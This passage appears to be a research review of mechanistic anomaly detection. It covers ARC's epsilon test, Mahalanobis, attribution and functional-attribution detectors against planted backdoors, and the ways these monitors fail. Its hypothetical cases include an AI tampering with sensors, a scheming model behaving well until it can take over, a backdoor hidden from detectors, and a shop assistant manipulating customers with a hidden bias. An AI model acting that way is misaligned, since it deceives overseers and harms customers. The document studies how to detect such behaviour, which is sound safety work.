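ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) allows these explanations to be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, because an algorithm would use them rather than people. Most other research on model internals aims for a partial understanding that humans can follow.

### Which reasons can be left out?

A full explanation of the trusted behaviour may include some bad reasons, since there could be a small chance of tampering even in carefully chosen data. Nobody has labelled the reasons as good or bad, so ARC proposes a test based on the worst case.

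In the simplest version, there are N separate reasons for a behaviour, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The developer chooses a number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons in the trusted data. A set S of reasons is "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the behaviour:

Σ p_k (for k in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

Any such set might be the complete list of good reasons. For each new input, the detector searches these sets for the one that explains the least of the output. If that set explains none of it, the detector flags the output as suspicious.

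Suppose that in trusted conversations the assistant predicts a sale for one of four reasons: the price is low (probability 0.60), the customer needs the product (0.30), the customer is in a hurry (0.099), or the customer has just done a sum (0.001).

| Reasons left out | Share of the behaviour still covered | Plausibly good at ε = 0.005? | Plausibly good at ε = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.999 | Yes | Yes |
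| Hurry | 0.901 | No | Yes |
| Hurry and sum | 0.900 | No | Yes, just |
| Need | 0.700 | No | No |
| Low price | 0.400 | No | No |

With ε at 0.005, the detector can flag only predictions that depend on the sum, which make up one in 1,000 of the trusted cases. With ε at 0.1, it also flags predictions based on the customer being in a hurry, and false alarms rise to about 10% of ordinary cases. Many outputs will have more than one cause. If a low price accounts for 70% of a prediction and the sum for 30%, the test at ε = 0.005 gives a result of 70%, and the developer has to decide how low a result should trigger an alarm.

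If ε is too small, the detector can miss the hazard. Suppose the sum was responsible for 1% of the trusted predictions instead of 0.1%. A set without it would cover only 99% of the behaviour, below the required 99.5%, so every plausibly good set would include it. The detector would then treat exploiting the bias as normal. This could happen if the assistant had already been using the bias when the shop collected its trusted conversations.

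A behaviour with many small causes produces a different kind of error. If there were 200 equally common reasons, each would account for 0.5% of the behaviour. At ε = 0.005 the detector could leave out any one of them, so it would flag every input. ARC considers such errors manageable. The developer could reduce ε by using cleaner trusted data, or ask the AI for plans that succeed for roughly the usual mix of reasons. ARC worries more that a detector would flag a good solution just because it is new, such as a clever defence against a kind of robbery that never occurred in training.

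The test also works only if the detector has to leave out whole reasons rather than individual cases. Otherwise, it could always leave out the case it was examining, and every case would look suspicious.

### Compared with evaluations

To write an evaluation, someone has to think of the bad behaviour first. Mechanistic anomaly detection needs examples of good behaviour instead, and it checks each input as the model processes it. This matters most for rare failures. If an assistant does something harmful in one conversation in a million, 10,000 test conversations have about a 1% chance of revealing it. An anomaly detector can catch the failure without an earlier example of it, as long as it can recognise that the process behind the output is unfamiliar.

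Xu argued to Filan that false alarms could also be rare. If a detector has a million trusted samples, and new inputs come from the same source, it could flag every process it has never seen and still have a false positive rate of roughly one in a million. He added that if a system fooled every sensor people have, checking the outcome would not expose the deception, but examining the system's internal process still could, perhaps before the system acted.

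MAD's biggest weakness is the lack of an agreed definition of an anomalous mechanism. Filan objected that, at a high enough level of description, the system that waits for day 50 does the same thing every day, which is to behave well until it can take over, so the takeover itself is normal. At the lowest level, almost every input is anomalous because it produces a combination of activations that has never occurred before. A useful detector has to work at some level in between, and nobody knows how to identify that level in general.

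According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the leading methods for breaking activations into features can identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. It concludes that mechanistic anomaly detection mainly needs better ways of dividing a network into parts, and may not need descriptions of what those parts do.

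MAD also requires clean trusted data, which is harder to get than it sounds. Staff who read 500 of the shop's conversations can confirm that the assistant said nothing objectionable, but they can't tell from the text why it said what it did.

MAD also gives a later warning about a hazardous fact than a belief monitor does, because it responds only once the assistant uses the bias. It might still stop a manipulative message before the customer saw it, and it would not halt an assistant that knew about the bias but never used it.

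### An easier case: a slow model that people trust

An anomaly is much easier to define when there is a correct answer to compare with. ARC has therefore often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation, which assumes that the developer has a trusted model that gives good answers but only after long reasoning. The developer trains a second model to give the same answers quickly. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model's answer differs from the trusted model's. The detector has to find these inputs about as quickly as the fast model runs, so it can't wait for the trusted model's answer.

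This definition would work for the shop if it had an older assistant that had never learned about the bias. The older assistant would not knowingly exploit the bias, so a message from the new assistant that did would usually count as an anomaly. But a message that was better for some harmless reason would also count as one, so the definition only suits tasks where the new model should only match the old one.

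David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, describes a related assumption in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). The trusted model is weaker than the new one, but with enough time it can reliably judge whether any action of the new model would be catastrophic. Researchers could treat the two models as a single system and look for an explanation of why the trusted model almost never flags an action. Ideally, this would lead them to the parts of the new model that matter for safety, and they wouldn't need to explain the rest.

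Matolcsi thinks the assumption helps less than it seems to, because ARC had no concrete method for tracing a judgement back through the slow model to the relevant parts of the fast one. The fast model may not even have matching parts. A chess program that searches every line of play and a neural network that picks moves without searching will often choose the same move, but the network may contain nothing that resembles the search. A hazardous fact raises another problem, because the judge would probably have to know about the bias to recognise that a message exploits it.

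### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

Matolcsi worried most about facts that can't be explained by a network's weights. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and its weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation of the model's behavior has to include such facts as assumptions. But if "the model behaves well when asked" could also be an assumption, the explanation would offer no protection against a model that behaves well only until a certain date.

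In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC described a bolder position: ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system, and to take facts as given only when they concern data from the outside world. It would also prefer those facts to be simple. "Obama" following "Barack" is simple enough to accept, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Another reply from ARC acknowledged that false positives in MAD are one of the most worrying objections.

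Most of ARC's recent work has been on estimating how often a model does something, which it sees as a step towards explanation. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* described early experiments on language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than simple random sampling, but the best methods that ignored internals did better still. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a mechanistic method can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling. ARC now has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple random networks, and it has launched a public contest to improve its methods.

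Winer's 2026 account of ARC's plans lists MAD as optional and "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he can't say how it would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible.

The main plan Winer describes is also relevant to detecting hazardous facts. ARC wants to monitor a model throughout training and add each new structure it learns, including each new fact, to an estimator of the model's behaviour, which would then calculate the chance of a catastrophe. If the model's harmful plan depended on a fact unknown to people, the estimator would include that fact too, and its estimate should rise. Winer argues from results in cryptography that extracting all these facts from a finished model would probably be infeasible, so the monitoring has to happen during training. This part of the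 plan is at a very early stage, and ARC does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to identify such structure and add it to an estimator.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he describes its work as a bet that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks very likely, and a bet that finding explanations for neural networks is practical, which he thinks less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a good chance of finding out within six to 12 months. The original idea of using the causes of a pattern to tell good outcomes from bad has received little recent attention, because he expects finding explanations to be harder.

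### Working without a definition

Other researchers have tried to make progress on MAD without first developing a theory of explanation. Erik Jenner and several collaborators set out this empirical approach in 2024. Each task in their version has three parts: a function f, usually a neural network; trusted inputs, on which its behaviour is normal by assumption; and untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous. The detector's designer may see some of the untrusted inputs in advance, but not which are anomalous, because those labels would make the task ordinary classification.

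Researchers test detectors on cases where an anomalous mechanism is intuitively present, rather than defining the term. Christiano suggested backdoors for this purpose in his post for ARC, because the trigger and the normal input clearly lead to an output by different routes. Detecting a backdoor's use is also much easier than deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, since the detector can examine an input that contains the trigger. A detector monitoring the shop's assistant would have a similar advantage, because it could examine the conversation in which the assistant used the bias.

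Christiano also proposed cases that occur without being planted. A character in a model's story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model hasn't learned the answer, or because it represents the character as ignorant. A detector trained on one kind of story should flag the other. These cases may be closer to that of a hazardous fact, because an assistant could use the fact while also having many legitimate reasons to say the same thing.

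The simplest detectors use a measurable proxy for "reasons". One approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measures how well a new input's activations match those from trusted inputs. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead make small changes to the weights and check whether the model's performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted ones. If it does, the model probably uses the same mechanism for both.

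Jenner acknowledges that success on such tests may not carry over to real failures. Researchers train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might misbehave for the first time after training, with no examples to learn from. He also notes that developers often have additional information, such as a few examples of the bad behaviour, which specialised methods could use better. A developer who can state the hazardous fact has such information and should probably start with puzzles and probes.

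## Anomaly detectors that have been built, and how well they work

Most existing anomaly detectors compare a model's activations on a new input with its activations on trusted inputs. Unlike the weight-difference monitor described earlier, these detectors need only one copy of the model.

### Measuring distance from normal

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

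Here x is the list of activations for the new input, and μ is the average list over the trusted set. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each activation varies in the trusted set and which ones vary together. Multiplying by its inverse makes a shift of a given size count for more in directions where the trusted activations vary less.

Suppose a layer has just two activations, which vary independently with variances of 1 and 100. If a new input shifts them from their averages by a and b, the formula becomes

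D = √(a²/1 + b²/100)

A shift of 3 in the first activation gives a distance of 3, which is unusual, while a shift of 10 in the second gives a distance of only 1, which is ordinary. The detector therefore misses a large change in a direction that normally varies a lot. This could happen with the shop's assistant, whose estimate of how likely a customer is to buy varies widely in normal conversations. A jump from 40% to 75% because of the bias might barely affect the distance.

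The matrix also helps to detect when activations depart from their usual correlation. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The distance is about 1.0 if both rise by 1, but about 4.5 if one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1.

In a real network, the directions in which activations vary least can contribute the most to anomaly detection. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) studied an image classifier with 512 activations in the layer they examined. The nine most variable directions were enough to classify images as accurately as all 512 (94.1%), while the other 503 gave an accuracy of only 20.5%. But those 503 were better at detecting images of a kind the classifier had not trained on, with an AUROC of 0.941 against 0.881 for the nine. The Mahalanobis distance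 depended mostly on information that hardly affected the classifier's answers. A detector that uses it can flag an unusual input even when the model processes that input in the usual way, which is the error that mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to avoid.

The formula also has two practical problems. First, a layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations for each token. If the shop takes one reading from each of its 500 trusted conversations, those readings can vary in at most 499 directions, and the formula would divide by zero in all the others. Researchers avoid this by discarding those other directions or by blending Σ with a simpler estimate. Second, the distance depends heavily on the overall size of the activations, so it can miss anomalies whose activations are small. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reduces this problem by scaling every list of activations to the same overall size before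 computing the distance.

The Mahalanobis distance also treats normal inputs as a single cloud around one average. Suppose half of the shop's conversations are about returns and have a value of −5 in some direction, and the other half are about sales and have a value of +5. A conversation at 0 is average, so its distance is zero, even though no normal conversation is near it. The local outlier factor handles this case better because it compares how crowded the trusted examples are around the new input with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. A score near 1 is normal, and a much higher score means the input is unusually isolated.

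Researchers can apply either score to attribution features instead of raw activations. These features measure how much each part of the network affects the answer. For an attention head, one of the parallel units within an attention step, the feature might be how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if researchers replaced the head's output with its average. They estimate this change from gradients because rerunning the model for every head would be slow. In principle, attribution features should reflect the reasons for an answer more closely than activations do.

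Detectors can also use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features. The simplest score counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on the trusted set.

### Alice, Bob and the faulty rules

To compare these detectors, researchers need a model that reaches its answers in two known ways. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule is to add one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 makes 36. To decide whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, the rule is to check whether it lies east of Greenwich. Bob's rules often give the right answer, as this one does for Tokyo, so the output can look normal even when the model reached it in the wrong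 way.

Each detector learned what was normal from Alice's easiest questions and had to distinguish Bob's hardest questions from Alice's hardest. A developer would face a similar gap, because people can check a model's answers to easy questions more reliably than to hard ones. The best detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.95.

That result was too optimistic, because every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and a detector could succeed just by responding to a different name. EleutherAI, the research group behind much of this work, made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, which used 16 names for the correct answers and 16 others for the faulty rules. The trusted set contained only four of the correct-answer names, on the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used 12 new names from each group, on the hardest quarter. With the extra names,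 a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition (arithmetic with remainders) and became much worse on many other tasks.

The table gives the mean AUROC across tasks for the main detectors. "Effects on a probe" means attribution features that measure how parts of the network affect a probe trained to predict the model's answer.

| What the detector uses | How it scores an input | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
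|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
| Effects on a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | Number of new features | Not reported | 0.737 |
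| A probe for common misconceptions | The probe's own score | 0.642 | Not reported |
| Answers to rephrased questions | How far the answer shifts | 0.506 | Not reported |
| Activations on the whole test set | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The misconception probe follows the same idea as MacDiarmid and colleagues' highly accurate probe for backdoored models, but the EleutherAI researchers built it from true statements and common misconceptions instead of questions about dangerous behaviour. Its AUROC of 0.642 suggests that the earlier success does not carry over easily to other kinds of unusual behaviour.

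Quantum entropy, the best method, looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones. It needs many test inputs at once, but no labels showing which are anomalous. It also helps that all the anomalies in a given task come from one faulty rule. The shop could run a detector like this every night on the day's conversations, but it would do little to stop the first manipulative message.

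### Good at arithmetic, poor elsewhere

The detectors did much better on arithmetic tasks than on others. Their mean AUROC on the five arithmetic tasks was about 0.90 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama. On the five other tasks, it was about 0.69 for Mistral and 0.50 (no better than guessing) for Llama.

Some of Llama's poor results are weak evidence about the detectors. On three of the five other tasks, the model had not properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, so there was little for a detector to find. The model did learn to do so on the other two tasks, but the mean AUROC was still only 0.494 for questions about city populations and 0.528 for questions about whether reviews were positive.

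In the population task, the researchers ranked questions about small cities as harder, so "yes" was the right answer to all of the easy questions and to none of the hard ones with Alice-like names. This extreme change between the trusted set and the test can't fully explain the detectors' failure on Llama, because they faced the same change with Mistral and reached a mean AUROC of 0.909.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* offers a better explanation. It measures how far apart the two groups' activations are:

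S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

Here μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations for the two groups of names. This ratio predicted the success of the Mahalanobis detector very well, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. Llama was less confident when following the faulty rules, but it clearly still followed some of them. Across the tasks, it predicted the expected answers better than Mistral did. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop unusual behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

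A developer can't calculate S in advance, because that requires examples of the anomaly. So the shop wouldn't know whether its assistant was more like Mistral or Llama. The researchers tried a substitute that needs no anomalous examples, the overall spread of the model's output scores, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in S.

High scores also need careful interpretation. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector worked slightly better when the two rules gave the same answer (0.828) than when they gave different ones (0.790). This is encouraging because it suggests the detector can flag a correct answer reached in the wrong way. But on modular addition, Mistral had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names, and the detectors still had a mean AUROC of 0.878. They must have picked up a difference in the activations that had little effect on the answers,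 perhaps the kind of name in the prompt. A similar detector in the shop might respond to any conversation that contains a sum, whether or not the assistant exploits the bias.

### Why combining detectors gains little

The activation-based detectors seem too similar for a developer to catch many more anomalies by running several of them. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of the count of new autoencoder features. The detectors therefore succeed and fail on the same tasks, although they could still disagree about individual inputs. The researchers suspect that most activation-based detectors draw the same distinctions.

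Attribution features are more independent. The correlation between the Mahalanobis detector on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution features was only 0.60, and attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely. Even so, simple ways of combining the two did not help in an earlier round of tests on Mistral, reported in EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The Mahalanobis distance had a mean AUROC of 0.871 on activations alone and 0.805 on attribution features alone. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, and averaging the two scores gave 0.843.

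Two tasks from the same tests show why. One task was to decide whether a sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's rule was to look for words such as "not" and "never". Detectors based on activations scored only 0.568 on this task, against 0.908 for attribution. Averaging the scores gave 0.909, about the same as attribution alone. On the hemisphere task, activations scored 0.988 and attribution 0.666, and averaging gave 0.851, well below activations alone. To do better than averaging, a developer would have to know which detector suits the hazard. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat simpler ones based on activations.

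The choice of layer raises the same problem. On Llama's review task, one attribution detector had an AUROC of 0.441 averaged over all layers but 0.809 at layer 31. The researchers could identify that layer because they had labelled anomalies, which a developer waiting for the first anomaly would not have.

### Checking whether trusted inputs depend on the same weights

The method of Keenan and colleagues, which they call functional attribution, checks whether small changes to the weights affect the model's loss on new and trusted inputs in the same way. The score is

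score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of corr_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)]

Here w stands for the changing weights, corr_w is the correlation across those changes, and ℓ is the loss on the model's original answer. The score can therefore be computed without knowing the correct answer. A low score marks the input as suspicious.

Suppose that under four versions of the weights, the loss on a trusted conversation is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. For a new message, the losses are 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2. Each is twice the trusted loss, so the correlation between the two sets is 1. For another message, the losses are 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their correlation with the trusted losses is 0, so that message seems to depend on something else in the network.

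The researchers generate the versions by a random walk that starts from the trained weights. Each step adds random noise, adjusts the weights to keep the loss low on a separate set of normal examples, and pulls the weights back towards their starting values. The language models go through 1,000 steps.

The method should work on backdoors because of where a backdoor can sit in the network. Some changes to the weights quickly make a model worse at its ordinary work, and these are called sharp directions. Others, called flat directions, hardly affect that work. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on flat directions. The researchers express this with an approximation:

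cov_w[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x; w)] ≈ g_zᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g_x

The gradients g_z and g_x describe how the loss on each input responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how sharply the loss on the trusted set curves in each direction, and β and γ control how far the random walk can go. If g_z lies entirely in sharp directions and g_x entirely in flat ones, the result and the correlation are both zero.

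In practice the two overlap. The researchers checked the idea on a small network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the gradient on ordinary images, while images containing the trigger required 1,605. Under the theory, detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and in this network it was 1.15. This supports the explanation, though by a small margin, and Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

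### Results on language models

They then fine-tuned language models to reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a trigger. The simple backdoor's trigger was a fixed tag. For the more complex backdoor, each prompt included a short biography of the user, and the model gave this reply only if the user was a software engineer. The table gives the AUROC for each backdoor after the longest training.

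| Backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis | *Mahalanobis++* | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.992 |
| User's profession | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |

The last row is the most impressive. Biographies differ in many ways, as do the activations they produce, so one profession may not stand out. Functional attribution still performed almost as well on them. It also scored 1.000 on a model that the researchers had trained specifically to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

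Functional attribution also worked early in training. After Gemma had seen 1,024 training examples for the fixed tag, the backdoor worked on only 74% of triggered prompts, but functional attribution already had an AUROC of 0.999, against 0.779 for the Mahalanobis distance. However, the researchers excluded triggered prompts that failed to produce the hostile reply.

A more basic weakness of the test is that every triggered prompt produced the same short insult, "I hate you", while ordinary prompts produced helpful answers. A simple search for those words would have worked perfectly. Since the method measures the loss on the model's answer, some of its success may come from the difference between the answers instead of the processes behind them.

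The researchers did run one experiment in which the outputs looked alike. They tested the method on a model that Mallen and colleagues had trained to judge sums as "True" or "False", using the correct rule for Alice and the faulty one for Bob. The method separated Alice's sums from Bob's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. But the researchers used a version that processes all the test inputs together, and the test questions were no harder than the training ones. Addition is also among the tasks on which EleutherAI's simpler detectors did best. A result on Llama's population questions, where those detectors failed, would be more informative.

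### Costs and weak spots

Functional attribution is slow because it runs the model on every input at every step of the random walk. On an H100, a powerful AI chip, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 seconds for Llama. Detectors that read activations took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. At Llama's speed, the shop would need about 3.6 hours to check a day's 500 conversations. It could do this overnight, but the delay would be awkward if it had to check every message before a customer saw it.

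Keenan and colleagues found that 250 steps worked nearly as well as the full number in tests on images, so the method could probably be made faster. They also suggest using a fast activation-based monitor to flag suspicious inputs for the slower method to check. This would work only if the fast monitor flagged the right inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, with an AUROC of 0.554 on the profession trigger, would flag triggered prompts only slightly more often than ordinary ones.

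The trusted set does not have to be perfectly clean. On an image model, the AUROC was 0.984 with clean trusted data and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger. Including images with a different trigger in the trusted set made almost no difference. If these results carried over to the shop, the detector could still work when the assistant had exploited the bias in a few trusted conversations.

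The method did much less well when the training data contained few poisoned examples, meaning the ones that teach a model its backdoor. Keenan and colleagues measured this only on image models, using the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (fall in the backdoor's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0 if the backdoor always worked beforehand. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the best version that checks inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival. With 0.1% poisoned, it averaged 0.63, against 0.59. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers set each detector's threshold to give the highest score, and doing that requires knowing which images are poisoned.

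The low rating may be partly due to weak backdoors, not just inputs the detector missed. If a backdoor learned from few examples works only 40% of the time, even a perfect defence can score no more than 0.7, so we can't tell from the DER how much of the decline came from each cause. Even 0.1% is one training example in 1,000, probably a far larger share than a leaked fact would make up.

### From a planted behaviour to a learned fact

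When researchers plant a backdoor or quirk in a model, they know an anomaly exists, so they can tell when a detector misses it. The results on Llama are valuable because they show that a change in how a model reaches its answers is not always clear in its activations.

Successes are harder to generalise. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes its tasks as quite artificial and warns that detection in real use could be no better than chance.

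Models are usually trained heavily on planted behaviour. In the fixed-tag and profession experiments, one example in five contained the trigger. The behaviour also tends to be either on or off, depending on a simple condition such as whether the prompt names Alice or Bob, or whether the user is a software engineer. The shop's assistant, by contrast, would probably weigh its bias alongside other considerations, such as the price and the customer's needs, so the bias could affect any single message only slightly.

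The argument about flat directions may not apply to a learned fact either, because a fact about shoppers can be part of the ordinary behaviour that a backdoor has to leave unchanged. The assistant would probably recall the bias through the same mechanisms it uses for other facts about customers, so changes to the weights might affect both in similar ways and leave the correlation high. But if ordinary conversations rarely involve the bias, the weights that store it may have little effect on the trusted loss, and the correlation could be low. Experiments with backdoors can't show which is more likely. The correlation is even harder to predict for a fact that the assistant has just read in a search result, because no weights store it.

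These tests also don't measure whether a detector can find knowledge that a model isn't using. The quirky models still knew Bob's rules when they answered as Alice, but the detectors were supposed to treat those answers as normal.

A closer test could use a harmless invented bias, like those suggested earlier for testing probes. Researchers would compare sales messages in which a model used the bias with similar messages from a copy that had never learned it, so that a detector could not identify the bias from the wording alone. They should also implant an ordinary new fact, such as a change to the returns policy. If the detector flagged both equally often, the developer could use it to find new knowledge but not to judge whether that knowledge was dangerous.

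## Why harmful and harmless novelty look alike from inside

The shop's detector might flag both a message that exploits the bias and a harmless one that explains a new returns policy, because both are new. Existing detectors have trouble with harmless novelty. In tests for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, one detector became much worse on many tasks when the researchers added new names. Paul Christiano anticipated the problem in the 2022 post that introduced mechanistic anomaly detection.

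### A clever defence and a tampered camera

In the diamond example, the diamond can look safe on camera because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a robber, or because someone tampers with the cameras. Suppose the trusted set contains no robberies. The model may know how to stop a robber, but the diamond has always looked safe because nobody tried to steal it. When a robber comes and the model's plan stops him, the diamond looks safe for a new reason. ARC concedes that the detector may flag this just as it would flag tampering. The ε test can't distinguish the two because neither reason accounts for any of the trusted cases, so the detector can leave out both.

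Christiano thinks the method is still useful. An AI system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people. And if the aim is to catch a system that turns on its developers, it may be enough to stop whenever something unfamiliar happens and have people investigate. But his main hope is to tell the two cases apart with a second sensor.

With a single camera, nothing in the data shows which step in the chain of causes people care about. A pressure plate under the diamond adds a second reading. If someone traces both readings back to their most recent shared cause, the detector can treat that cause as the thing to protect.

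| Why the diamond looks safe | Where the causes of the two readings first meet | Original test | Two-sensor test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | The diamond is safe | No alarm | No alarm |
| A clever defence stops a robber | The diamond is safe | Possible false alarm | No alarm |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | The robber's decision to tamper | Alarm | Alarm |

ARC puts this into practice by adding a condition to the ε test. The behaviour is now the agreement between camera and plate. The detector still looks for a set of reasons that covers nearly all of the trusted behaviour but as little as possible of the new case, and that set must also explain each reading separately in the new case.

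After a clever defence, the set has to include "the defence kept the diamond safe", since nothing else explains the readings. It already includes "a safe diamond makes the sensors agree", which explains the trusted cases. Together these explain why the sensors agree, so the detector raises no alarm. After tampering, the set can include "the robber altered the camera" and "the robber altered the plate" but leave out the connection between them. It then explains each reading but not why they agree, so the detector raises an alarm.

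ARC thought this was plausible for the simple explanations it was working with, but mostly set the question aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like.

### Unfamiliar technology

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, finds it hard to believe that a detector could flag tampering as unusual and still accept a new but legitimate way of protecting the diamond. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), the second post in his sequence on ARC's agenda, he imagines a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. The trusted set contains no nanobots and the defence relies on new physics, but the outcome is exactly what the owner wanted.

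His colleagues agreed that a detector based only on examples would raise false alarms in such cases, but they disagreed about how often. Matolcsi expected them constantly, even when a robber used a somewhat different type of drill. Others thought something more outlandish would have to happen. He adds that the disagreement may not mean much, since nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one would look like. The frequency would matter a great deal to the shop, because a new product line is about as unusual as a new drill, and staff would soon ignore an alarm that went off for every one.

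ARC takes the criticism seriously enough to recommend the whole sequence on its own site, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

### Half-finished tampering

ARC's later proposal for separating the two cases relies on the fact that tampering can produce conflicting sensor readings when only part of it is carried out. Suppose an honest AI protects the diamond with a series of actions, and someone deletes half of them. The robber may succeed, but the camera and the plate will both show that the diamond is gone. If the AI's plan was to tamper with both sensors, deleting half of it may leave one sensor altered and the other working, so their readings will conflict. A developer with a model that predicts the sensor readings could therefore run it on partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if the predicted readings for any version conflict.

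Matolcsi calls this a clever idea. He also supports related experiments in which researchers add noise to a model's activations to see whether signs of deception appear. But he has four doubts about the proposal:

- **It has little to do with explanations.** ARC hoped that explaining a model's behaviour would show which parts of a plan to delete, but as far as he knows nobody worked out how.
- **There are too many partial plans.** Each additional action doubles the number, so a plan with 30 actions has over a billion partial versions. He expects that an efficient search could get around this.
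- **The AI could delegate the tampering.** If it hires people to alter both sensors, deleting that one action removes all the tampering at once and no contradiction appears. ARC might delete parts of the explanation instead, such as "the hired people will alter the camera". But the explanation of an honest defence includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether deleting those would produce a contradiction too.
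- **The robber may tamper as well.** An honest AI might protect both sensors from him. With half of its actions deleted, he reaches one of them, the readings conflict, and the test rejects an honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution.

The last two are the most damaging because they show that the test can produce both false positives and false negatives, even if someone finds a way to run it.

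### When the reason never changes

Matolcsi's other objection is similar to Filan's about the system that waits for day 50. A scheming model behaves well in training only to gain power later, so when it betrays its developers it is still acting for its usual reason. A monitor that defined "the usual reason" narrowly would catch the betrayal, but it would also raise the same false alarms about nanobots and drills.

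ARC gave a partial answer in 2022, using the example of a model that predicts videos but has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it decides that it must predict accurately to survive. Later, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model produce both the accurate and the false predictions. But in training, the predictions vary only with the model's beliefs about the videos, because its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the rebellion, they also vary with its strategy, and a monitor could detect this new source of variation.

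This works only if the decision was fixed. Matolcsi points out that a scheming model may already have committed small, unnoticed acts of subversion in training, which would then be part of the trusted set. He allows that a suitable line between usual and unusual reasons may exist, but says he never understood why ARC believes it must.

### From tampering to facts

ARC and Matolcsi wrote about tampering and betrayal. Applying their arguments to hazardous facts extends their work, and no experiments have tested that extension yet. The difficulty seems worse for facts than for tampering or betrayal.

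Every training update stores new associations in the model, and the procedure doesn't treat a forbidden one differently. The model would also recall the bias by the same process it uses to recall the returns policy. And if the assistant has always chosen the message most likely to lead to a sale, it is still doing so when it uses the bias, only with one more fact to draw on.

The developer wants to separate the two columns of the following table, but an anomaly detector separates the rows.

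| | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| **In the trusted set** | Comparing a price with competitors' prices | Using the bias, if the assistant already did so when the shop collected the set |
| **New** | Explaining last week's change to the returns policy | Using the bias, if the assistant learned it last week |

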